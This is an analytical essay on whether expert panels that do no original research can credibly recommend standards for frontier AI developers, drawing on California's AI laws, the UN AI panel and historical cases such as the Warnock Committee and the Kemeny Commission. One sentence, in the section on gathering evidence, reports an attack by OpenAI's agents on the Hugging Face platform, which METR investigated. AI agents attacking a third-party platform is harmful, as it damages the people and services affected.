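# Can expert panels without original research credibly recommend standards for frontier AI developers?

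## What is an expert panel, and what does it mean for one to do no original research?

An expert panel is a group that a government, legislature or international organisation appoints to advise on a question. It cannot make binding rules, and it may dissolve after one report or sit for decades. Governments have long relied on such panels. The US federal government created at least 471 commissions, committees and boards from Theodore Roosevelt's presidency through Calvin Coolidge's, according to a count cited in *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (Hagenstein, 1977).

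Governments now ask such panels what developers of the most capable AI models should be required to do, often wanting an answer within weeks or months. Many of these panels run no experiments, cannot examine the developers' systems, and include few people who build such systems. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether their recommendations are credible and whether anyone could apply them as rules.

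An expert panel with no special access to AI developers will mostly see what those developers have decided to publish, although some laws do compel disclosure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, found that AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also set the risk thresholds above which they hold a model back, without standard evaluation or outside verification. The panel wrote that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas drugs and aircraft go through independent assessment.

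Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but the moment for deciding may have passed by the time it exists. This is a reason to ask for advice early, but it doesn't make that advice more reliable.

### Developers, standards and verifiers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because "most capable" changes from month to month, lawmakers have used computing power as a stand-in. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. A federal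 bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold. The main advantage of such a threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether it will cross it. It is a rougher guide to what a model can do, and the California act requires a state department to consider each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether the definitions need to change.

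A standard is a stated requirement that is specific enough for someone to check whether a developer complies. "Developers should take safety seriously" is too vague to be a standard. The Californian act sets a clear one by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Other duties in the act are looser. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds. An outsider can check that the framework exists and that the company follows it, but the act provides no measure of whether the thresholds are any good.

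An independent verification organisation is a body outside the developer that tests models or checks the developer's safety claims. In September 2026, California defined the term in a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), as an auditor that a state agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics for doing so. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. California does not require developers to hire one, but Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis. An expert panel might recommend that developers submit to outside testing, as one of California's panels did, and a verifier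 would carry out the tests.

### Five kinds of body

People use "panel", "commission" and "committee" almost interchangeably, and a body's name is a poor guide to its powers. It matters more who appoints the members and what they can make other people do.

An inquiry commission sets out to establish what happened or what should be done. In the United States, both presidents and Congress create them. In *Congressional Commissions*, Straus (2025) counts more than 170 that Congress has created since 1989, and defines a congressional commission as a temporary, independent, multimember body that advises Congress, reports to it, and has at least some members chosen by legislators. Such a commission may hold hearings, analyse data, do research or visit sites, and its powers vary with the statute that created it. In Britain, a minister can set up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. The inquiry's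 chair can compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents, which matters greatly when one side holds the evidence.

A standing advisory committee gives a government department or a president continuing advice. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs the membership and operation of such groups. About 1,000 federal advisory committees of all types were active in a given year around 2008, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Most of the members are volunteers. The column, written by people who had worked with many of them, reports that important documents are often buried in a bureaucracy and that a committee can reach them only through a helpful member of staff. Such a committee can ask for what it needs, but it generally has to rely on cooperation to get it.

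A scientific assessment panel reports on the state of knowledge. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts assess the evidence while governments help to frame the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. The UN's AI panel, which has a standing mandate to assess the evidence on AI, is the same kind of body, though governments are less involved. The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from over 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It therefore does not recommend standards for developers. An earlier, temporary UN group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI of 2023–2024, did give policy advice.

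A legislative committee consists of elected members chosen by their chamber or its party leaders. It can call witnesses, and committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas. It is an expert panel only in a loose sense, because most of the expertise comes from its witnesses. However, its members can put their recommendations into a bill and vote for it.

A rule-drafting group writes, or helps write, a requirement that another body may then adopt. An agency or a standards organisation usually convenes the group. Under California's verification law, for instance, the state agency must assemble working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups help the agency identify standards, but the agency makes the decisions.

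Bodies of the same kind can also serve different purposes. *Modelling the role of social science research within commissions* (Social Science Space, 2011) summarises a 1985 model by the researchers Louis and Perlman, which lists four: finding facts, redefining a problem, lending legitimacy to a decision already taken, and bargaining between interests. Research is more likely to shape the conclusions when the purpose is to find facts than when it is to put off a decision. A government that wants to delay a decision, or to legitimise one already taken, has little reason to pay for an investigation.

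### How a panel gathers evidence

Original research means gathering evidence that did not exist before or that outsiders could not access. Experiments and surveys count, as does forcing a company to disclose its records. The table orders panels' methods by how much new evidence they can produce.

| Method | What it yields | A body that has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation among members | The members' own judgement | The advisory panel to the international AI safety report |
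| Hearing witnesses | What witnesses choose to tell | The House of Lords committee on AI that reported in 2018 |
| Synthesis of published work | An assessment of other people's studies | The IPCC |
| Commissioned studies | New findings from outside researchers | The Kerner Commission on the American riots of 1967 |
| The panel's own investigation or testing | New facts that the panel establishes itself | The presidential commission on the 1986 *Challenger* accident |

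A panel does "no original research" if it only deliberates, hears willing witnesses or synthesises published work. The phrase does not imply low quality, since a careful synthesis may be far better evidence than a small, hurried experiment. But the three methods differ so much in rigour that readers can learn little from the label unless they also know which of them a panel used, and how.

A panel can deliberate with little effort, and its deliberation is hard for an outsider to check. According to the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page on the British government's website, the advisory panel in the table has members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, and it advises the chair on how the report should develop. Such advice can catch mistakes and gaps, but if a panel offered nothing else, readers would have to rely on the members'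 reputations alone.

Hearings let a panel learn from witnesses who know things its members don't, and a good questioner can expose a weak claim. But the panel still depends on who agrees to testify and what they are willing to say. Several witnesses may also repeat the same test result from one company, which counts as only one piece of evidence. However, a committee that forces a developer to produce unpublished test records has done original research, even if it does so in a hearing.

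Synthesis varies the most in rigor, from reviewers who state their search rules in advance, account for what they left out and send drafts through several rounds of criticism, to authors who cite the papers they happen to know. Much of the difference depends on how much time they have. Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and that its biodiversity counterpart takes three, and he says these long cycles allow a thorough review of drafts. The UN's AI panel has to report every year. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, and in that time it also had to devise its own working procedures.

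A synthesis also has the faults of its sources, and more time would not fix that. A critique in Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. The criticism is accurate, but it isn't clear what other evidence the panel could have used. Where developers produce most of the evidence, a synthesis cannot confirm their findings, but it can at least mark which ones have been independently confirmed.

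Commissioned studies and direct investigation can supply new evidence, but they can be expensive. When METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few temporary panels could pay that much themselves. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so an investigator can produce new evidence and still depend on the company it is investigating.

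### Salient, credible, legitimate and specific

The usual test of scientific advice comes from research on environmental policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argued that efforts to use science are more likely to succeed when they make information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Advice is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make. It is credible if its factual claims and reasoning give good grounds for belief. It is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept the process behind it as fair, open and independent. The argument rests on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. Researchers have since applied the test in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health advice, with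 "quality" and "relevance" in place of credibility and salience.

Cash and colleagues were explaining why some advice has an effect and some does not, rather than whether the advice is right. A government may adopt a recommendation based on thin evidence or ignore a sound report. The column in Communications of the ACM discusses two reports from one committee, which advised the US president on information technology. The 1999 report helped to bring about one of the largest increases in funding for basic computing research, but policy leaders largely ignored the 2005 report on cyber security. The column describes both as well grounded, specific and the work of highly qualified members.

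The three qualities can also conflict. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, says that heavy government involvement can compromise a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can leave its findings irrelevant to them. In the negotiations over the UN panel's design, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

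A panel that recommends standards must also be specific about who must do what, by when, and how anyone will check. Panels have long fallen short of this. The US Public Land Commission of 1879 proposed sorting federal land into classes such as arable, mineral and timberland, but Hagenstein cites a historian's finding that its report made little effort to set criteria for the sorting or to settle how it would happen. The commission did attach draft statutes, which were more concrete than its recommendations. Almost a century later, another land commission, on whose senior staff Hagenstein had served, also found it easier to recommend that criteria be set than to specify them. He partly blames the wish for unanimity, because panels often reach consensus by making their recommendations vague.

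Vague recommendations can also hide a lack of evidence. A panel can recommend "adequate safeguards" without having seen how any safeguard performs, but to set a maximum failure rate for developers, it would need to know what rates are achievable and how to measure them.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Testers can find out whether a safeguard works by attacking it and counting how often it fails, but no test can settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of value. The Californian act, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Whether a given model could contribute to such an incident is a hard factual question, but no experiment could show that the threshold should be 50 people rather than 40.

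A panel's authority on factual questions rests on what its members know and how they reached their conclusions, so a panel without access to developers' test results may lack the grounds to be believed. Access matters much less when the question is how much risk the public should bear, but technical expertise matters less too. Forty computer scientists have no better claim to decide that question than forty other citizens. Any standing they have comes from whoever appointed them and from how fairly they listened to the people who would bear the risk.

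Policymakers are often more divided over values than over science, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. It attributes the broad support for the *Challenger* commission to the fact that both main American parties wanted to find the cause of the disaster and fix the space programme. A privacy committee at the Department of Homeland Security questioned the government's plan for a national standard for driving licences. Many technical experts shared its concerns, but its report seems to have had little effect, because the committee and the administration held different values.

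In practice, most recommendations about AI mix questions of fact with value judgements. Suppose testers find that a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model. Whether that is enough depends on what someone could do with the instructions from the one successful attempt, which is a question of fact, and on how much of that danger people will accept in return for the model's benefits, which is a value judgement. If a panel writes only "99 per cent is sufficient" and doesn't set out the two judgements separately, readers cannot tell how far the figure rests on the members' knowledge and how far on their tolerance for risk.

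## Have panels led by non-specialists set standards that lasted?

People may object that a panel of outsiders doesn't know the field, or that it gathered no evidence of its own. The two problems often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. Four well-documented bodies combined expertise and research in different ways.

| Body | Who led it | Original research | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
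| Warnock Committee, UK, 1982–84 | A philosopher | None; members weighed submissions | About two years |
| Kemeny Commission, US, 1979 | A mathematician who ran a college | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, technical analysis | Six months |
| Asilomar conference, US, 1975 | Molecular biologists | None; participants judged risks from what they knew | Four days |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, US, 2009–11 | A former state treasurer | Subpoenas, interviews, hearings | About a year and a half |

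Asilomar is the only one of the four that specialists ran, and it shows what they did with a similar task.

### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day rule

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, when no British law dealt with embryos outside the womb. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards. Warnock later recalled that ministers wanted advice on whether to permit IVF at all. Her colleagues included scientists, doctors, legal experts, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. Warnock was not a specialist, but some members could explain the biology.

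The Warnock Committee ran no experiments but invited views. Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field responded, 21 of them in person, along with 695 members of the public. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, the legal scholar Hammond-Browning (2015) reviewed the organisations' submissions and found 97 that bore on embryo research, of which 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 took no clear position.

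Some secular bodies opposed embryo research, and at least one religious body would have allowed some of it. Southampton University's law faculty wanted Parliament to prohibit experiments on embryos, and the Royal College of General Practitioners called them unethical, partly because an embryo cannot consent. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis held that an embryo's value rises gradually between conception and birth. It would have allowed research in the earliest stages if the purpose was to prevent suffering and there was a good prospect of saving lives.

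Most of the committee's members came to a similar gradual view, although Hammond-Browning found no other submission that put it so clearly. The committee did not explain how it had weighed the evidence, nobody has published the submissions, and the House of Commons Library has since mislaid most of its copies. Members learned from the consultation which objections they would have to answer, but it can't have determined their conclusion, which was a moral choice that they had to defend as one.

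A gradual view implies that research must stop at some point but not when, so the committee used biology to choose the limit. At about two weeks, a groove called the primitive streak appears on the embryo. One streak means one potential body, so this is also roughly the last moment when an embryo can split into identical twins. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, the members also knew that the spinal cord and nervous system had not begun to develop by then, so the embryo could not suffer. They recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Within that limit, licensed researchers could use embryos and even create them for research.

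The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* points out that an American government report had already suggested the 14-day limit in 1979, though the United States never wrote it into law. The biological reasons for the limit don't single out one day either. A contributor to the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* finds the argument from twinning odd, since an embryo in a research laboratory was never going to become one person or two. That objection seems right. The lack of a nervous system is a better reason, but it would justify stopping at day 12 just as well.

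Warnock accepted that the choice of 14 days was partly arbitrary. She denied that the committee had chosen the number at random, but she thought the law needed a clear limit and that a fixed number of days would provide one. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

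The line was usable because it was a fixed number of days. If the committee had recommended only that researchers treat embryos with proper respect, laboratories would have interpreted that differently, and an inspector would have had to establish what it meant before finding a breach. To check a limit in days, the inspector needs only the date of fertilisation and the laboratory's records. The statute does mention the primitive streak, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, argues that "primitive streak rule" would strictly be the better name. But the law also sets a number of days, not counting time in storage, so nobody has to resolve a dispute about what they saw under a microscope. The computing threshold in California's AI law has the same advantage, and it is similarly arbitrary at the margin.

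The committee also recommended a regulator to do the checking, which became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* reports that Warnock later named the creation of the regulator and the 14-day rule as the committee's two best results.

In February 1985, less than a year after the committee reported, MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's private member's bill to ban research on IVF embryos, but the bill never became law. Hammond-Browning, drawing on a history by Michael Mulkay, attributes Parliament's later reversal to scientists who presented a united front while their religious opponents divided. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive past the limit. The committee supplied a workable proposal, but other people had to argue for it for six years before it was enacted.

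The rule's long life is impressive, but for most of that time it did not restrict researchers. The Nuffield Council notes that until 2016 no one had managed to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for as long as the rule allowed. Once scientists could reach the limit, they and others began asking to extend it. At a conference in 2024, the UK regulator recommended extending it to 28 days, and the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* explains that this could help researchers understand miscarriage and genetic conditions. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research*, a note by the law firm Bristows.

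Warnock opposed an extension when researchers first approached the 14-day limit. She thought the public needed more time to understand the work, as it had needed the six years before the 1990 Act. Her argument relies on public consent rather than anything special about the fourteenth day, which is consistent with how the committee chose the number. A 14-day limit is easy to enforce because it is clear, but that is no argument against a 28-day limit, which would be equally clear.

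### The Kemeny Commission and Three Mile Island

Unlike Warnock's committee, which had to decide what to allow, the commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed in April 1979 had to find out what had happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two weeks earlier, a pump there had stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but it still needed cooling, and a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

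Cooling water drained away for more than two hours. An emergency system began pumping in a thousand gallons a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than a hundred because the gauge they had learned to watch seemed to show too much water. The lack of water severely damaged the core.

The commission's chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In a published speech, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979), he admitted that in April he had known nothing about how a nuclear plant worked and had never heard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency he was about to investigate. His 11 colleagues included a state governor, a trade union president, a sociologist, a journalism professor, the head of an environmental group and a woman who lived near the plant. One was a professor of nuclear engineering.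 Their opinions on nuclear power ranged from strong support to strong opposition.

The commissioners had a large full-time staff, however, which grew to more than 60 people, including engineers, doctors and lawyers, many on loan from government agencies such as NASA. In May Congress gave the commission power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the staff took more than 150 sworn depositions, reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and obtained computer analyses from national laboratories. The commission had six months from its first meeting to finish its work.

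Early reports had blamed the operators, and at first the commissioners were inclined to agree. But at the first hearing under oath, every operator testified that nothing in his training had prepared him for what he faced. The staff checked this and found that nobody had programmed the training simulator to reproduce the conditions of the accident. The written emergency procedures were confusing enough to lead a reader to the wrong action, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators had made the decisive mistake, but the commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident of this kind was eventually inevitable.

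The document that contributed most was a memorandum by an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the plant's steam system. The lawyers found it in one company's papers after Kemeny, on his chief counsel's advice, signed subpoenas demanding every document a company held on the plant, though he privately thought the idea mad. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had also turned off the emergency water. The engineer worked out why the gauge had misled them and, 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, urged his colleagues to warn other plants.

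The warning got lost between two departments. Their chiefs eventually discussed it at a coffee machine, but remembered opposite things about what they had agreed. The company failed to act on the memorandum but had no motive to hide it, since it did not criticise the company's equipment. A panel that relied on willing witnesses might never have learned of the memorandum, even if all of them were honest, because no one would have known to ask for it.

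The commission criticized the regulator even more harshly. The agency's inspector had checked the damaged reactor's records shortly before the accident but had not examined any equipment. A trainee operator could fail the safety systems part of the licensing exam and still pass overall. The agency could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and then no individual plant had to solve it before getting a licence. An agency inspector had also worried about the Ohio incident, and he finally reached two of the agency's five commissioners a week before the accident. Kemeny's group concluded that nobody was really running the agency and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside.

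The commission was a mixed group, yet 36 of its 44 recommendations were unanimous and none of the others drew more than one vote against. Its members also voted on three versions of a temporary halt to new construction permits. These got six, six and four votes when seven were necessary, although eight of the 12 members voted for at least one version. The evidence they had all seen brought them close to unanimity on what was wrong with the training, the procedures and the agency, but not on whether the country should stop building reactors in the meantime. The commission openly declined to say how safe is "safe enough" and left that to the political process.

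Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, accused the commission of writing carefully to avoid clear answers and remarked on the industry's relief. He had a point about the moratorium, on which the commission failed to give an answer, but the report was blunt about operators and regulators. A better criticism is that many of the recommendations were not yet standards. For example, the commission told the agency to set "higher organizational and management standards" for companies but did not write those standards itself. Some recommendations were concrete, such as requiring operators to pass every portion of the licensing exam.

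Ten years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) reviewed each recommendation. Every licensed company had revised its training under a national system of accreditation. The agency required each company to have a simulator, had raised the pass mark for operators and had stationed a resident inspector at each site. State and local authorities had improved their emergency plans and practised them with the companies every two years. The claims about simulators and resident inspectors would be hard to fabricate, but the general claims of improvement deserve some caution because the agency was assessing its own reforms.

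The recommendation to replace the agency's commissioners with a single administrator fared worse. Four of the five commissioners opposed it, and the president and Congress gave the chairman more authority instead. The Senate passed a bill for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act on it. Carter set up an independent committee to monitor the agency and the industry, chaired by a member of Kemeny's commission, but it lasted little more than a year. The agency accepted recommendations to demand more of the companies but resisted those that would have reduced its leaders' power.

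### Asilomar and the specialists

Scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, set standards for their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her course instructor was alarmed and contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the experiment and how another of Berg's students, with two other scientists, showed in 1973 that bacteria could copy animal genes.

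The danger now looked less remote. In 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking colleagues to pause experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They then called a meeting for February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause.

About 150 people attended the four-day Asilomar conference, almost all of them scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists. No one had measured how often an altered bacterium might escape or what it would do if it did, so the participants estimated the risk of each type of experiment and matched it to one of four levels of containment, from minimal to high. The lowest level called for only ordinary precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Riskier work also called for biological containment, meaning host organisms that could not survive outside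 the laboratory. The participants voted on a draft, which the organisers revised after the meeting and published in June as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

Setting standards before measuring harm was defensible, because waiting for measurements would have meant either extending the pause or doing the experiments without rules. Relaxing a strict rule later is also easier than recovering an escaped organism. But the organisers had other reasons to be strict. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Berg warned that if the recommendations looked self-serving, someone else might impose standards on them, and he said that they "must start high and work down". A participant told the radio station Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers at the meeting had also warned that if the scientists were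 not careful, people who knew less and had less sympathy for the research would step in.

The recommendations influenced government rules in the United States, and Michigan Public reports that the safety protocols are still influential. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the legacy in the idea that scientists should govern themselves, not in the specific rules. Both judgements can be right if the practice of matching containment to risk survived, but not every 1975 decision about which containment level an experiment needed.

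Critics have mostly objected to what the meeting left out. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that the participants focused on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends", and excluded the ethics of altering human genes. In a message printed in *Spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision to have the research's main funder develop voluntary controls.

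Both quotations come from campaigners, but the record of commercial interests supports part of their complaint. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Berg knew about it. One of the inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco then broke the rules that came out of Asilomar in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during that race.

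Even so, narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible. Specialists in bacteria and viruses could compare the risks of two experiments over four days, but it is hard to believe they could have agreed on human genetic engineering or on who should own the results. They also had no particular standing to decide those questions for everyone else. But a technical standard can make a technology look settled while the larger questions remain open. Hurlbut criticizes Asilomar on these grounds, and argues that scientists' self-government has bred distrust in the long run, though it may win acquiescence for a while.

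### The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission investigated more than the other three panels, but its members still did not agree. Congress created it in May 2009 to examine the causes of the previous year's financial collapse. Leaders of the Democratic majority chose six members and Republican leaders chose four. None of the ten was a sitting member of Congress. The chairman, Phil Angelides, had been California's treasurer, and several others had experience in economics, banking or market regulation, so the group knew more about its subject than Kemeny's had.

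The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had a professional staff, subpoena power and far more time than the Kemeny Commission. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of public hearings and collected millions of pages of documents. In January 2011 the six Democratic appointees endorsed a report that called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, reckless risk-taking by financial firms and excessive borrowing. All four Republican appointees dissented. Three wrote a joint statement with a longer list of causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed government housing policy.

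The split was already visible before the report came out. In December 2010, Blahous's *How to Run a Successful Commission (or Not)* described how the members had divided by party over whether to miss their legal deadline, and again over a rule that gave each dissenter nine pages in the 512-page commercial edition. Blahous expected readers to dismiss the report as a partisan exercise. He had worked for President George W. Bush's commission on Social Security and was not a neutral observer. Because he had not yet seen the published report, his column is evidence about how the commission behaved, not about whether its findings were correct.

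He blames poor leadership. In his account, the chairs of a federal budget commission that reported the same month won an 11–7 vote for a controversial plan by listening to members on both sides and including some of what each wanted in the text. Leadership may well have mattered, but the majority also held six of the ten seats, so it could publish a report without persuading anybody. Kemeny had at first proposed requiring eight of 12 votes for a recommendation, because he thought people would listen only if there was enough consensus behind it. His colleagues settled on seven.

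The question was also harder to agree on. Kemeny's staff could trace a stuck valve and a lost memorandum. Nobody can establish in a comparable way how much of a financial crisis came from weak regulation and how much from housing policy, because several causes acted at once and nobody can rerun the decade without one of them. Each party had already committed to a rival explanation, and members could use the same documents to support either. Party appointment alone doesn't explain the result, since the 9/11 Commission had five members from each party and reported unanimously.

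The commission set no lasting standard. Congress had asked it to explain what caused the financial crisis rather than recommend reforms, and had already passed its main financial reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, in July 2010, six months before the report appeared. The commission's interviews and documents remain useful to historians.

### What four cases can show

The Warnock Committee, which did no original research, set the most durable precise standard. It had to decide how much protection an embryo deserves, which is a question of value that an experiment would not have answered. Its members could rely on existing science for the biology they needed to find a sensible place for a line. They chose a line that people who disagreed about embryos could apply in the same way.

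If Kemeny's commission could only have taken submissions on nuclear safety, as Warnock's did on its own subject, its twelve members would probably have heard that the operators were at fault, as the early reports held, and might have recommended better operators. The commission had to take sworn testimony and search company files to show that the training, the procedures and the regulator were all deficient. Its lack of expertise did little damage because it could hire experts and compel evidence, but a lack of access would have done much more.

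But even panels that investigated did not settle everything. Kemeny's members agreed on the causes of the accident but split over the moratorium, and the financial commission could not agree even on causes. The Asilomar scientists were specialists and quickly agreed on a narrow technical question, but people have argued ever since about the questions they left out.

These four cases prove very little about panels in general. All four are famous, so they leave out the many panels whose reports nobody remembers. They also differ in so many ways, including subject, country, decade, leadership and voting rules, that we cannot tell which difference produced which result. Warnock's 14-day limit may have lasted as much because embryologists could not reach it for decades as because of anything her committee did. A standard can also last without being right. If research past 14 days had been possible,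 the rule might have delayed useful work.

The 14-day rule shows that a panel without original research can produce a lasting standard, and the financial commission shows that a panel's members can still disagree after a thorough investigation. These are single cases, so a government cannot use them to estimate how likely its next panel is to succeed.

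## How often do governments act on commissions, and why?

Governments act on commissions fairly often, but the rate depends on how one counts. *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, by the political scientist Jordan Tama, cites the first systematic study, published by Thomas Wolanin in 1975. It found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of 99 American commissions. The British record looks much worse. *The Hillsborough Law should be a starting point for reform*, by Norris, cites a review of 29 public inquiries since 1994, which found that only 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, about a fifth, had led to action.

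The two figures are compatible. If a government adopts one important recommendation out of 20, Wolanin would count the commission as a success and the British review would record an adoption rate of 5 per cent.

### American national security commissions

Tama studied why some commissions have more influence than others, using all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency in 1981 and the end of 2006. To qualify, a commission had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen and have a deadline of four years or less. He later extended the data to January 2009 and released it as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013).

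He measured a commission's influence by whether the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book. The 9/11 Commission got the highest score, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on assigning women in the armed forces got the lowest, 1.33.

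Tama's statistical tests supported the predictions that commissions have more influence if they follow a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch creates them and if they have a narrow mandate. He considers a crisis the most important factor, because it makes the existing policy unpopular and leaves politicians looking for a proposal they can agree on. The executive can appoint members faster than Congress, and its appointees tend to be less divided by party. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and then to campaign for what they agreed on. Surprisingly, commissions formed to deflect political pressure tend to produce more reform than those formed to promote a policy.

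Unanimity matters in this theory because it shows politicians that people from both parties can accept a proposal. But it can't be enough on its own. In a magazine article, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama reports that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, so many unanimous commissions must have scored at or below the median.

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the book's statistical chapter, also tests the rival idea that commissions with more expertise have more impact. It concludes that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility, meaning their independence, their members' stature and their bipartisan make-up, than to specialised knowledge. If this is right, a panel of respected people with little technical knowledge could be very influential, and its influence would be weak evidence that it understood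 the subject.

The impact scores are fairly rough. Each rests on two to 20 interviews, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, points out that Paul Bremer's terrorism commission scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next 18 months. The Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in 1995–96, scored 2.78, but Johnson thinks it did more. He isn't neutral, because he had worked for Aspin–Brown, but the Bremer score does look strange.

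Tama replied that officials can take account of quiet changes inside an agency that a researcher would miss. That is a fair defence of asking officials, but a weaker one of asking commissioners and their staff, who have an obvious reason to think their work mattered.

Crises also create pressure for reform whether or not anyone appoints a commission, so Tama used case studies to check whether commissions had made a difference of their own. In several of them, officials told him that a reform would not have happened without the commission. By contrast, Amy Zegart, another political scientist, found that agencies had carried out very few of the proposals made by intelligence commissions in the 1990s. Tama attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of a comparable crisis in that decade and partly to Zegart's stricter test, which counted only proposals that were implemented, while his counted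 any that were adopted.

### Two commissions and September 11

The 9/11 Commission had the most influence of any in Tama's data, yet it met only one of his three conditions. It followed a disaster, but Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Its members made up for this by agreeing with one another and by lobbying hard.

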